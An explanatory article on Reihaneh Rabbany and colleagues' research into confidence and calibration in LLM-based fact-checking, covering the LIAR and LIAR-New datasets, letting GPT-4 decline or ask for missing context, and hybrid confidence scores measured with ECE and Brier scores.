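# Reihaneh Rabbany on uncertainty quantification in LLM-based fact-checking

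## Why a model that checks facts needs reliable confidence

Reihaneh Rabbany is a computer scientist at McGill University whose work includes detecting misinformation online. Since 2023 she has co-written a series of papers on using large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to check facts. A user gives the model a claim, the model returns a verdict, and the papers are about how much to trust that verdict. Uncertainty quantification is the attempt to express that trust as a number.

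### Rabbany and her collaborators

Rabbany earned her doctorate at the University of Alberta and was a postdoctoral fellow at Carnegie Mellon University before joining McGill, according to *Reihaneh Rabbany*, her profile at Mila, the Quebec artificial intelligence institute. She is a member of Mila, heads McGill's Complex Data Lab, and holds a research chair from CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Her interest in online politics predates LLM chatbots. *AI research detects online trolls in Canadian election* (Davidson, 2019) covered her McGill team's work shortly before that year's federal election.

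In 2020 Rabbany began working with Jean-François Godbout, a political scientist at the Université de Montréal, on a project called "Being politic smart in the age of misinformation". CIFAR, which funded the project, describes its method as graph mining, which searches for patterns in networks of linked accounts or pages. Fact-checking with a language model instead examines the wording of the claim. Kellin Pelrine worked on this approach with Rabbany from at least 2021, when they published a paper on how well simple text-based misinformation detectors perform. Schmidt Sciences' *Kellin Pelrine* lists Rabbany and Godbout as his doctoral supervisors. He now leads technical work on frontier safety at the research organisation FAR.AI.

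Rabbany's own statements concern the stakes. Brooks (2025), in *Reihaneh Rabbany, Mila*, quotes her as saying that people's actions and decisions are "highly influenced by the information we receive". She gave the example of COVID-19, when material people saw online affected whether they would take a vaccine, sometimes with lives at stake. She also said that politicians' decisions often follow public opinion, which often follows what people see online.

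Rabbany's position on model confidence is known from joint papers. The central one is *Combining Confidence Elicitation and Sample-based Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Misinformation Mitigation* (Rivera, Godbout and colleagues, 2024). According to its statement of contributions, Mauricio Rivera led the research and the writing, Pelrine supervised, and Rabbany and Godbout advised. The argument for reliable confidence is therefore the group's, and attributing any one sentence of it to her would be a mistake.

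### The case for a confidence number

The group assumes that no fact-checking model will be right every time. In *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, an early study of GPT-4 as a fact-checker, Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023) wrote that there is "no path to a perfect classifier" (a classifier sorts claims into categories such as true and false). They wanted systems that "fail gracefully" by showing people which predictions are certain enough to rely on and still offering something useful about the rest.

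A wrong verdict can do more harm than no verdict, because someone who might have looked up a dubious claim has a reason not to once a tool has called it true. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, summarise research on users which found that people are likely to act on a wrong answer that sounds confident and to double-check a correct one that sounds hesitant. Language models increase this risk because their training rewards convincing answers. Rivera and colleagues write that the models often appear overconfident and that their errors can sound as reasonable as their correct answers.

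Suppose two models each judge 90% of claims correctly. One gives low confidence to most of the claims it gets wrong, and the other sounds equally sure of every verdict. A newsroom using the first could pass the doubtful verdicts to a human fact-checker and rely on the others. With the second, the staff would have to recheck everything or accept that one verdict in ten is wrong without knowing which. Yet the two models would tie on a leaderboard ranked by accuracy. Hedging on every answer wouldn't help either, because the newsroom still couldn't tell which verdicts to recheck.

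Many people already ask chatbots such questions. The Canadian Press, in *Many Quebec voters got false election information from chatbot, MPs hear* (2026), reported an estimate by Aengus Bridgman, a McGill political scientist who led a study of chatbots during the campaign, that 40% of Quebec voters had asked a chatbot for election information before the October 2026 provincial vote. His colleague Taylor Owen told the same parliamentary committee that 39% of ChatGPT's voting advice in the last three weeks came from an error-filled hobby website built by AI. Most Quebec newsrooms had blocked chatbots from collecting their articles, so the chatbots used other sources.

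This case also shows a limit of the argument, because the problem was in the source. A model that accepts a bad source can repeat its errors with consistently high confidence, so a confidence score would have helped those voters only if it fell when the evidence was poor. Bridgman proposed that companies meet a higher standard on election questions, because chatbots do as little work as possible on each query. Reliable confidence could plausibly help there too, by identifying the questions that need a longer search.

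### Truthfulness and confidence

With its basic prompt, the group has the model rate a statement from 0 (definitively false) to 100 (definitively true). This score measures how true the claim is, while confidence is the chance that the model's verdict is correct, whether that verdict is "true" or "false". Scores of 3 and 97 therefore express equally high confidence, in "false" and "true" respectively.

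A score in the middle of the scale can mean either that a claim is partly true or that the model doesn't know whether it is true. For example, a politician might quote a correct unemployment figure but credit it to the wrong government. A model that knows the history well could rate that claim at 50 and be quite sure that it is half true. The same model might also give 50 to a claim about last week's vote in a small town because it knows nothing about the vote. A reader who sees only the score can't tell these cases apart. This matters in practice because Veracity, the public fact-checking app that came out of the collaboration, also reports a score from 0% to 100%, according to IVADO's *Transparent AI to verify information* (2026).

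For clear-cut claims, the truthfulness score can reasonably be treated as the probability that the claim is true, so that a 3 becomes 97% confidence in "false". This fails on half-truths, and even on other claims the model's scale may not match the fact-checkers' scale. When Pelrine and colleagues looked for the cut-off that best divided GPT-4's scores into "true" and "false" on one standard dataset, they got 71 rather than the expected 50. GPT-4's scores were skewed towards "true", so a score of 60 was better read as "false".

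Doubt can also have different causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the claim itself, which may be ambiguous or lack context, while epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model knows. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend declining to answer when the claim is ambiguous, and searching for evidence or training further when the model lacks knowledge. Rivera and colleagues focused on epistemic uncertainty. They call their confidence score "uncertainty", on a scale from 0 (definitely uncertain) to 100 (definitely certain), so a high "uncertainty" means the model is sure.

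### Measuring calibration

A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches its accuracy, so about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Calibration is a property of a set of verdicts. A single right or wrong verdict can't show whether 80% was the correct confidence.

The commonest measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the verdicts into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts in each group, and averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

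ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here N is the number of verdicts and nₘ is the number in group m. Rivera and colleagues used ten groups of equal size. The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in each verdict, cᵢ, and the outcome, oᵢ, which is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − oᵢ)²

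Lower is better for both. A Brier score of 0.25 is a useful reference point because assigning 50% confidence to every verdict produces it, however many verdicts are right.

Take 100 verdicts. The model gives 50 of them with 90% confidence, and 35 of these are right. It gives the other 50 with 60% confidence, and 30 of these are right. The gap is 0.20 in the 90% group and zero in the 60% group, so

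ECE = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10

For the Brier score, each right verdict at 90% confidence adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, a right verdict adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The total over the 100 verdicts is 0.35 + 12.15 + 4.80 + 7.20 = 24.5, so the score is 0.245. Nearly half of that total comes from the 15 mistakes made at 90% confidence.

Replacing the model's confidence scores with 65% for all 100 verdicts lowers ECE to 0, since 65 of the 100 are right. It also lowers the Brier score, to 0.2275. Both measures improve, but the confidence no longer separates good verdicts from bad ones, so an editor could not use it to decide which to recheck. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that predicting the overall accuracy every time can push ECE towards zero.

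The Brier score is a better measure here because it is lowest only when the probabilities match the true frequencies. Assigning 70% to the first group and 60% to the second gives a score of 0.225, slightly lower than the score for assigning 65% to both. The difference is small because the two groups have similar accuracy.

A third measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), covers only how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 means no separation.

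| Confidence in the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.555 |
| 65% and 65% | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.5 |
| 70% and 60% | 0 | 0.225 | 0.555 |

AUROC also has a limitation. It depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so it is the same whether a model gives two groups of verdicts 90% and 60% or 70% and 60%. Suppose the first group has 50 verdicts, of which 70% are correct. An editor who tolerates one error in ten would publish the whole group at 90% confidence, including 15 mistakes, but would send it back for checking at 70%.

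ECE also depends on how one groups the verdicts. Suppose a model gives 50 verdicts at 80% confidence, of which 60% are right, and 50 at 60% confidence, of which 80% are right. As two groups, they give an ECE of 0.20. As a single group, they have an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 70%, so the ECE is 0. A difference of a few hundredths between two methods is weak evidence that one is better calibrated unless both used the same grouping.

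### The LIAR dataset and closed models

All of these measures require knowing which verdicts were right. For this, the 2024 paper used LIAR, a dataset of nearly 13,000 short political statements that William Yang Wang released in 2017. Each statement has one of six labels from the American fact-checking site PolitiFact: "pants on fire" (both false and ridiculous), "false", "barely true", "half true", "mostly true" or "true".

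Researchers usually merge the six labels into two classes, split down the middle. Models do badly on the full scale. In tests by Rivera and colleagues, a March 2023 version of GPT-4 matched the six-way label 28.58% of the time and the two-way label 66.98% of the time, and they suggested that the finer labels may be too subjective. But merging puts "half true" on the true side and "barely true" on the false side, so a small difference in a fact-checker's judgement can change whether a model's verdict counts as right or wrong. A calibration score on LIAR measures how well a model's confidence predicts agreement with PolitiFact's merged labels.

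A confidence number can come from the probabilities a language model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes. For a one-word verdict, a researcher with access to these probabilities could compare the value for "true" with the value for "false". But companies that sell closed models often withhold them, which Rivera and colleagues gave as a reason to look for methods that work without logits, the raw scores used to calculate the probabilities.

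Even with access to a model's probabilities, users could not simply rely on them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after their first stage of training, but that the later stages, which teach them to follow instructions and please human raters, damage calibration even where accuracy rises. After that later training, the confidence a model states in words is sometimes better calibrated than its raw probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also found no calibration results in developers' public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

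Someone who sees only a closed model's answers can still get a confidence number in two ways. They can ask the model for one, called a stated confidence, or they can ask the same question several times with the model's randomness switched on and compute a sample-based score from the answers, for instance from how well they agree. Getting a stated confidence takes at most one extra query per claim, while sampling takes as many as the researcher chooses, which was ten per claim in most of the 2024 experiments.

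## 2023 to early 2024: letting the model decline, or ask for missing context

A fact-checking system can withhold a verdict when it is uncertain. Rabbany's group tried this in 2023, before its work on repeated answers, when Pelrine and colleagues let GPT-4 decline to judge a claim. They also found that much of the difficulty came from the claims themselves, because many statements PolitiFact had checked leave out information that anyone would need to judge them. In a follow-up paper in January 2024, the model asked for that information.

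### Statements that lack context

Pelrine and colleagues built a new dataset, LIAR-New, from 1,957 statements that PolitiFact checked between September 2021 and November 2022. Nearly all of GPT-4's training data was older than that, so the model was unlikely to have memorised the verdicts. Three annotators then labelled each statement by whether someone could judge it as worded. Their instructions gave examples of each label:

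- **Possible** (927 statements): the claim is clear enough to check, as in "the earth is flat".
- **Hard** (581): important context is missing, but a reader might recover it. For "Senator X is against the $15 million cut", one could try to work out which cut the speaker meant.
- **Impossible** (449): nobody can recover the context, or there is no claim at all. "The senator said the earth is flat" could refer to any senator in history, and "on the shape of the earth" asserts nothing.

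These labels are judgement calls. In an earlier round with only two labels, the annotators disagreed on 72 of the 200 statements that two of them had labelled. Adding the "Hard" label helped, but 342 statements still received both a "Possible" and an "Impossible" vote, and the annotators had to resolve those conflicts afterwards.

When GPT-4 had to answer true or false, its accuracy nevertheless followed the labels, at 91.0% on Possible statements, 74.0% on Hard ones and 71.0% on Impossible ones. RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model that the group trained on LIAR, did better on Impossible statements (76.2%) than on Possible ones (71.9%), which shouldn't happen if a system is really checking facts. The researchers suspected that RoBERTa had learned cues particular to this kind of data, which would not help it elsewhere.

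The problem extends well beyond LIAR-New. In a later paper from the group, *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) had eight experts and an AI annotator examine samples from 29 sets of claims. All nine found that at least half of the claims were impossible to assess properly without searching for evidence. Even with web search, LIAR and LIAR-New fell short of the paper's standard that at least 75% of a dataset's claims should be checkable.

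### Letting GPT-4 decline

The group's plain prompt asked GPT-4 for a 0 (false) or a 1 (true). GPT-4 sometimes replied 0.5 anyway, so the researchers wrote a new prompt that told it to answer 0.5 if it was uncertain or the statement lacked context, and not to make assumptions.

GPT-4 then declined 306 Impossible statements (68% of them), 352 Hard ones (61%) and 248 Possible ones (27%), for a total of 906. It declined more often where it should, but still gave a verdict on about 140 Impossible statements. It was 92.3% accurate on the statements it answered, compared with 81.2% on all statements with the plain prompt.

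Accuracy is a poor guide on LIAR-New because about 85% of its statements are on the false side. A program that called everything false would be more accurate than GPT-4, which scored 81.2%. The group therefore also reported macro F1. The F1 score for "true" combines the share of "true" verdicts that are right with the share of true statements that the model finds, and macro F1 averages this with the same score for "false". Calling everything false would get a macro F1 of about 46%. Letting GPT-4 decline raised its macro F1 from 68.8% to 76.8%.

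Accuracy improved partly because GPT-4 skipped harder statements. If GPT-4 had kept its plain-prompt accuracy on each of the three groups, the new mix of statements alone would have raised its overall accuracy to about 85%. The remaining seven or eight points must come from which statements it declined within each group, or from verdicts that changed with the wording of the prompt.

GPT-4 was also right on 91.4% of the Impossible statements it chose to answer, which is surprising if these statements cannot be judged. The researchers read a sample of its explanations for these statements and found that its correct verdicts tended to rest on general knowledge, an assumption that the claim was about the United States, or luck. These verdicts agree with PolitiFact's, but they hardly count as fact-checks.

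### What declining costs

Accuracy on answered claims is hard to interpret without coverage, the share of claims the model answers, because a model could score 100% by answering one easy claim and declining the rest. On the older LIAR dataset, GPT-4 declined 914 of 1,267 test statements, or 72%. Its accuracy on the statements it answered was 82.2%, 14 points above the group's best result with a verdict on every statement.

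Converting the percentages into approximate numbers of verdicts makes the cost visible:

| Dataset and prompt | Coverage | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR-New, must answer | 100% | 1,590 | 370 |
| LIAR-New, may decline | 54% | 970 | 80 |
| LIAR, must answer | 100% | 840 | 420 |
| LIAR, may decline | 28% | 290 | 60 |

On LIAR-New, letting the model decline removed about 290 wrong verdicts and about 620 right ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong verdict does more than about twice as much harm as a right one does good. Pelrine and colleagues argue that wrong answers can be much more harmful than no answer in fact-checking. That seems right for a public chatbot answering questions about vaccines, but it is less obvious for a newsroom whose staff must check every claim the model declines.

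A single score doesn't distinguish declining from answering. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that overall accuracy counts declining as a wrong answer, while a hallucination rate counts it as a right one. The paper instead reports coverage and the error rate on answered questions separately.

Newer models show the same trade-off. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave two sizes of one model the same evidence for 300 claims and let them answer "not enough information". The larger model was right on 81% of the claims it decided, and the smaller one on 75%. But the larger model decided only 146 claims, while the smaller one decided 203. Counting correct "not enough information" answers, the larger model got 156 claims right and the smaller one 186, so which is the better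 fact-checker depends on whether one measures accuracy on decided claims or total correct answers.

Another of the 2023 tests also lacks coverage figures (the share of statements kept), which weakens its results. The researchers dropped every statement to which GPT-4 gave a truthfulness score from 49 to 51. On LIAR-New, this raised accuracy from 71.3% to 81.1% and macro F1 from 60.5% to 64.3%. Dropping the equivalent band for RoBERTa barely changed its macro F1 (60.3% to 60.7%). The researchers took these results as a sign that GPT-4's middling scores carry useful information about its uncertainty.

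The models probably lost different numbers of statements, but the paper doesn't report how many. GPT-4 answers in whole numbers and could often give 50, whereas RoBERTa's output can take any value between 0 and 1 and may rarely land between 0.49 and 0.51. Removing the same number of statements from each would have been a fairer comparison.

How often GPT-4 declined also depended on the language of the statement. With the scoring prompt, which did not mention declining, it refused to rate only one of the English statements in LIAR-New, but it refused 107 of the same statements in French, 92 of them Hard or Impossible. Accuracy also varied with the model version. On LIAR, it fell with the plain true-or-false prompt from 66.5% for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to 56.0% for the June version. Anyone relying on such a prompt would have to retest it after each update.

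### Turning scores into probabilities

Answering 0.5 tells a user that the model is unsure, but not how sure it is of its other verdicts. To get probabilities, Pelrine and colleagues divided GPT-4's truthfulness scores by 100 and applied Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to examples with known labels:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × s + b)))

Here s is the score between 0 and 1. The group fitted a and b so that the resulting probabilities matched the labels as well as possible on LIAR's validation set, 1,284 statements kept separate from the test set.

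If the fitted values were a = 3 and b = −2.13 (numbers invented for illustration), a score of 71 would become a probability of 50%, matching the cut-off the group had found for GPT-4 on LIAR. A score of 50 would become 35%, and a score of 100 would become only 70%. The curve can correct both a bias towards "true" and overconfidence.

GPT-4's raw scores were not well calibrated. After Platt scaling, the expected calibration error was 5.9%, measured with ten equal groups on the predicted probability that a statement was true.

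This is a decent result, with some drawbacks. The scaled probabilities were rarely close to 0 or 1, so an editor would seldom be confident enough to publish a verdict unchecked. The curve also keeps the scores in the same order (as long as a is positive), so it can't make GPT-4 better at distinguishing true claims from false ones. And SqueezeBERT, a small language model, was the best calibrated in the comparison but not the most accurate, with an unremarkable 63.1% accuracy on LIAR.

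Platt scaling also depends on labelled examples that resemble the claims people will submit. About 56% of LIAR's test statements fall on the true side, compared with 15% in LIAR-New, so a curve fitted to LIAR would probably overstate the chance that a LIAR-New statement is true.

### Asking for the missing context

When the model declines to assess a claim, the user gets no answer. In *Uncertainty Resolution in Misinformation Detection*, Orlovskiy, Thibault and colleagues (2024) tried to get the missing context from the user. Web search, the obvious alternative, often requires the information that is missing. For example, it's hard to look up what "the senator" said without knowing which senator.

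Three people labelled the most important piece missing from each of the 1,030 Hard and Impossible statements in LIAR-New, using five named categories and an "other" category. The five named categories, which covered 97.2% of the cases, were the speaker or person, the location, the textual context or subject, non-textual evidence such as a photo or video, and the date.

The categories help decide whether to ask the user for missing context or search for it. Only the user can say which image is meant in a claim that begins "Image shows Donald Trump's new Christmas card", but a claim about a CBS News report on a shooting in Buffalo contains enough detail to search for. In a sample of 100 statements, the researchers preferred asking the user in 94% of the cases with missing non-textual evidence, but in only 41% of those with a missing date.

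Later tests of web search partly supported this division. In *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection*, Tian, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that search helped most when textual evidence was missing. Search made some models markedly worse when the speaker or, especially, the location was missing. The researchers suspected that these models had retrieved information about the wrong person or place.

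The question-and-answer method used two copies of GPT-4:

1. The first copy read the statement, chose the category of the most important missing information and wrote a question about it.
2. The second copy played the user. It had the PolitiFact article, but its instructions limited it to the kinds of detail a user could be expected to know.
3. The first copy judged the statement again with the answer in hand. It could still reply 0.5.

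One statement linked vaccines to the death of a four-year-old who had appeared in vaccination posters. The category method produced a question about the child's identity, and the simulated user named a boy from Argentina. A generic prompt produced a broad request for more detail, and the simulated user replied that the boy had died of pneumonia, not because of vaccines. That reply gives away the verdict, and someone who already knew it would not need a fact-checker. Narrow questions were therefore easier to answer and made the simulation more realistic.

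The results, all in per cent, were:

| Condition | Macro F1 | Accuracy | Statements resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must answer, no added context | 56.54 | 79.44 | 93.49 |
| Must answer, after a question | 68.90 | 81.10 | 90.30 |
| May decline, no added context | 71.76 | 91.28 | 16.70 |
| May decline, after a question | 85.43 | 91.03 | 22.72 |
| May decline, full article without its verdict | 96.71 | 99.16 | 69.41 |

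"Resolved" here means that GPT-4 gave a verdict. When GPT-4 could decline, the question raised the share of statements resolved by six percentage points, from about 172 statements to 234. Orlovskiy and colleagues describe this as a 36% improvement, which is correct in relative terms, but GPT-4 still declined more than three-quarters of the statements. Even with the full article, it was undecided on about 31%.

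Macro F1 rose from 71.76 to 85.43, but the two figures are not directly comparable because they cover different sets of answered statements. Accuracy hardly changed, and the data contain so few true statements that a handful of verdicts could shift macro F1 considerably. The results where GPT-4 had to answer are better evidence that the questions helped, because they cover nearly the same statements and macro F1 still rose by 12 points.

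Two of the researchers also judged whether a user could answer each question, without knowing which method had produced it. On a sample of 100 statements, they rated 89% of the category-based questions answerable, compared with 51% of the generic ones. No actual users took part, and the group left testing with them to future work. The simulated user always had the right article, but a real person may have seen only a cropped screenshot and not know who said the words in it, or may confidently name the wrong speaker.

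### Questions that facts can't settle

Some claims cannot be checked no matter how much context the user adds, such as who made them or when. In *What do people want to fact-check?* (2026), which Rabbany co-wrote, Ghafouri, Sallami and colleagues asked 457 people to submit statements they were personally unsure about to an AI fact-checker. The researchers classed 21.4% of the 2,473 claims they collected as impossible to settle with evidence ("roughly one in four" in the abstract), including moral judgements, matters of taste and speculative predictions.

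The exact share is uncertain because a language model assigned the labels and no human checked them. The model was also instructed to choose "unverifiable" in most borderline cases between that label and "indirect", which covers claims that need expert interpretation, and this probably raised the share. However, the same method put only 3.1% of claims from FEVER, a standard fact-checking dataset built from Wikipedia, in the unverifiable category. The fact-checker still gave the unverifiable claims truth scores, which averaged 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. A user could easily read such a score as "probably false", even though evidence can't decide the question.

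Letting the model decline may now help less on claims that do have a factual answer. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, tested a GPT-5.4 system that could search for evidence and return "uncertain". It answered 93.7% of 95 claims and was right on 97.8% of the ones it answered. The same model with ordinary web search answered every claim and was right on 97.9%. Both systems made two mistakes, and the one that could decline also left six claims undecided.

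Five of those six rested on web pages, news or forums, so the system may have had good reason to be cautious. But 95 claims are too few to show a small benefit, and every one had a true-or-false answer, so "uncertain" was never the correct response. In the study by Ghafouri and colleagues, it was correct for about a fifth of the claims people submitted.

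## January 2024: combining stated confidence with repeated answers

A model can state high confidence in a wrong verdict or repeat the same wrong verdict when asked again. Stated confidence and consistency across repeated answers don't always fail on the same claims, so combining them might catch more mistakes than using either alone. Rivera and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 in a paper they posted in January 2024 and published that March in the proceedings of a workshop on uncertainty in language processing.

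### BSDetector, the source of the method

The design comes from BSDetector, a method for spotting unreliable answers from any chatbot. Chen and Mueller built it for models that return only text (*Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, 2023). BSDetector takes one answer as the reference, samples five more, and measures how far the samples contradict the reference. It then asks the model twice whether the reference is correct, with "correct", "incorrect" and "I am not sure" as the options. The final score uses fixed weights of 0.7 for consistency and 0.3 for the model's self-assessment.

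On grade-school maths problems, BSDetector's scores for GPT-3.5 Turbo had an AUROC of 0.951, compared with 0.831 for the self-rating alone and 0.660 for a simpler form of sampling. On commonsense questions the figures were 0.769, 0.506 and 0.583. These are large gains in ranking right answers above wrong ones, but Chen and Mueller did not report ECE, so their results don't show whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right. Researchers still use BSDetector for comparison, as in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026).

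### The procedure

Rivera and colleagues adapted BSDetector to truthfulness scores. For each statement:

1. GPT-4 writes an analysis and then a truthfulness score from 0 to 100, at temperature 0. This is the reference verdict.
2. GPT-4 answers the same prompt k more times at a higher temperature. In the main experiment k was 10 and the temperature 1.0.
3. A formula turns the k scores into a sample-based score, U_obs, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
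4. A second prompt shows GPT-4 the statement with its reference analysis and score, and asks how certain that answer is, from 0 to 100. Divided by 100, this is the stated confidence, U_verb.
5. A weighted sum combines the two:

U_hybrid = αU_obs + (1 − α)U_verb

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature 1, the model draws from its own probabilities, so a token with an 80% chance appears 80% of the time. Lower temperatures make the most likely token even more likely. With only two candidates, at 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes the probabilities to about 94% and 6%. At 0, the model should always pick the most likely token.

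GPT-4's scores varied a little even at temperature 0. Pelrine and colleagues had run it ten times on LIAR's test set with a shorter prompt, and the scores for a typical statement had a standard deviation of 2.2 points at temperature 0 and 7.7 points at temperature 1. At temperature 1, the highest and lowest scores were more than 50 points apart for only 40 of the 1,267 statements.

The weight α sets how much the sample-based score counts. Chen and Mueller had fixed their weight in advance, while Rivera and colleagues chose α by 4-fold cross-validation. They split the data into four parts, chose the weight on three, tested it on the fourth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. This method needs some statements with known verdicts, but it doesn't retrain the model.

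### Asking for confidence in one step or two

Rivera and colleagues also tried asking for the truthfulness score and the confidence in a single prompt. Asking in two steps worked better, with an ECE of 0.260 versus 0.313 and a Brier score of 0.319 versus 0.355. Accuracy was also slightly higher, at 65.96% versus 63.94%.

An ECE of 0.260 is still poor. With both prompts, GPT-4 mostly stated confidence between 70% and 90%, but only about two-thirds of its verdicts were right. Chen and Mueller had avoided a 0–100 scale because they found that models nearly always rated themselves above 90. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) found that stated confidence was still systematically too high in later models.

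GPT-4's confidence ratings were somewhat informative. In the two-step version, 68.6% of its verdicts were right when it rated its confidence above 50, and 52.1% were right when it rated it below 50. A user could reasonably treat a rating below 50 as a warning that the verdict is close to a coin toss. But most ratings were high, and a rating above 50 added little to what a user would know from GPT-4's overall accuracy.

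### Six ways to score repeated answers

The group compared six formulas for the sample-based score. Five of them look at how the answers relate to one another or to the reference:

- **Self-consistency** is the share of samples that give the most common score.
- **SelfCheckGPT**, adapted from an earlier method for detecting hallucinations, is the share that exactly match the reference score.
- **PredClassMargin** is the margin between the most and least frequent answers.
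- **Normalised standard deviation** measures the spread of the scores.
- **Deviation-Sum** adds up each score's distance from the average score.

Exact matching is crude on a 101-point scale because it treats 90 and 85 as a disagreement, even though both mean "almost certainly true". The last two formulas avoid this, but their values rise as the answers diverge, so they have to be reversed before being used as confidence.

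The sixth formula, SampleAvgDev, was the group's own and gave the best ECE. It is the average distance of the answers from 50, the midpoint of the truthfulness scale:

SampleAvgDev = (1 / k) × Σᵢ |aᵢ − 50|

Here aᵢ is the i-th truthfulness score. The idea is that a score far from the midpoint indicates certainty, and that averaging over several answers gives a steadier estimate than using one.

SampleAvgDev, which averages the distances of sampled scores from 50, can give contradictory answers higher confidence than consistent ones. Suppose five samples give a claim scores of 90, 85, 95, 80 and 90. Their distances from 50 are 40, 35, 45, 30 and 40, which average 38. If another claim gets scores of 95, 5, 90, 10 and 95, three samples rate it almost certainly true and two rate it almost certainly false, but the average distance is 43.

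The formula gives high scores to extreme answers, whether or not they agree. It also gives the lowest possible score to five answers of 50, even if the model is quite sure that the claim is half true. Averaging the answers before taking the distance from 50 would fix the first problem. The consistent set would still get 38, but the contradictory set would get 9.

The second step of the procedure offers little protection. If the distances run from 0 to 50 across the dataset, rescaling turns 38 into 0.76 and 43 into 0.86. Say the model states 85% confidence in its verdict on the first claim and only 60% on the second. With α at 0.9, the value the group ended up with for SampleAvgDev, the hybrid scores are

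0.9 × 0.76 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.769

0.9 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.834

so the contradictory claim still comes out ahead. Other ways of combining the two signals do penalise contradiction. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* tested one that adds up the stated confidence behind the majority answer and divides it by the total stated confidence. If every sample came with the same stated confidence, the first claim would get 1.0 and the second 0.6.

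This flaw may have mattered little on LIAR, because GPT-4 rarely reversed itself. But if the answers seldom contradict each other, repeating the question can't add much either. The group's temperature test also suggests that most of SampleAvgDev's performance comes from how extreme a single answer is. At temperature 0, where the ten answers should be nearly identical, the method had an ECE of 0.168 and a Brier score of 0.286. At temperature 1, the ECE was somewhat better (0.139) and the Brier score slightly worse (0.291).

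### Results on LIAR

All the main results use LIAR's two-way labels and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 (GPT-4-0314), with ten samples at temperature 1:

| Sample-based score | ECE alone | ECE in hybrid | Brier alone | Brier in hybrid | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 0.226 | 0.119 | 0.303 | 0.324 | 0.4 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.179 | 0.119 | 0.354 | 0.330 | 0.7 |
| PredClassMargin | 0.267 | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.316 | 0.4 |
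| SampleAvgDev | 0.139 | 0.076 | 0.291 | 0.334 | 0.9 |
| Normalised standard deviation | 0.361 | 0.112 | 0.421 | 0.322 | 0.8 |
| Deviation-Sum | 0.376 | 0.133 | 0.423 | 0.321 | 0.6 |

Adding stated confidence lowered ECE for all six scores. Rivera and colleagues recommend the SampleAvgDev hybrid, which had the lowest ECE, but acknowledge that stated confidence plays a minimal role in it because α is 0.9. In the self-consistency and PredClassMargin hybrids, stated confidence got more than half of the weight.

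The two spread-based scores did worst when used alone. Rivera and colleagues attribute this to the scores clustering at the low end of the scale. Spread scores would also cluster there if they had not been reversed, because GPT-4's answers usually differ little, so this may not have been a fair test of spread as a signal.

More samples improved most of the methods, but often only slightly. Self-consistency's ECE fell from 0.246 with two samples to 0.226 with ten. SelfCheckGPT and PredClassMargin improved more, while SampleAvgDev already had a good ECE with few samples, which matters because each sample adds to the cost. Pelrine and colleagues spent about $23 to run the analysis-then-score prompt once over LIAR's test set at October 2023 prices. At that rate, a reference answer and ten samples would cost about 20 cents per claim, not counting the confidence question.

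### Conflicting evidence on calibration

The Brier scores don't support the claim of better calibration nearly as well. They got worse for three of the six methods, including the recommended one, which rose from 0.291 to 0.334. Every Brier score in the table is also worse than 0.25, the score for assigning 50% confidence to every verdict.

ECE and the Brier score measure different things, so they can move in opposite directions. But the gap between them has a limit, and the recommended hybrid's scores seem to exceed it. The calculations below are not in the paper and use only its published figures.

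If all the verdicts in a group have the same confidence, the Brier score splits into two parts:

Brier score = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × (accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ)² + Σₘ (nₘ / N) × accuracyₘ × (1 − accuracyₘ)

The first part is calibration error, calculated with squared gaps. The second is the variance of the outcomes, which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half the verdicts in every group are right.

For the SampleAvgDev hybrid, the average gap is 0.076. If every group had that gap, the first part would be 0.076², or about 0.006, and the Brier score could be at most 0.256. Uneven gaps would make the first part larger, but it can't exceed 0.076, because no gap is larger than 1 and so squaring the gaps can't increase them. The Brier score could therefore be at most 0.326, which is still below the reported 0.334.

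The split ignores how confidence scores vary within each group. If each of the ten groups covered a tenth of the scale, this variation could add about 0.05 to the Brier score, but only if the more confident verdicts in every group were the wrong ones. A Brier score of 0.334 is therefore not strictly impossible alongside an ECE of 0.076, but the two are very hard to reconcile if both measures compare the same confidence scores with whether the verdicts were right.

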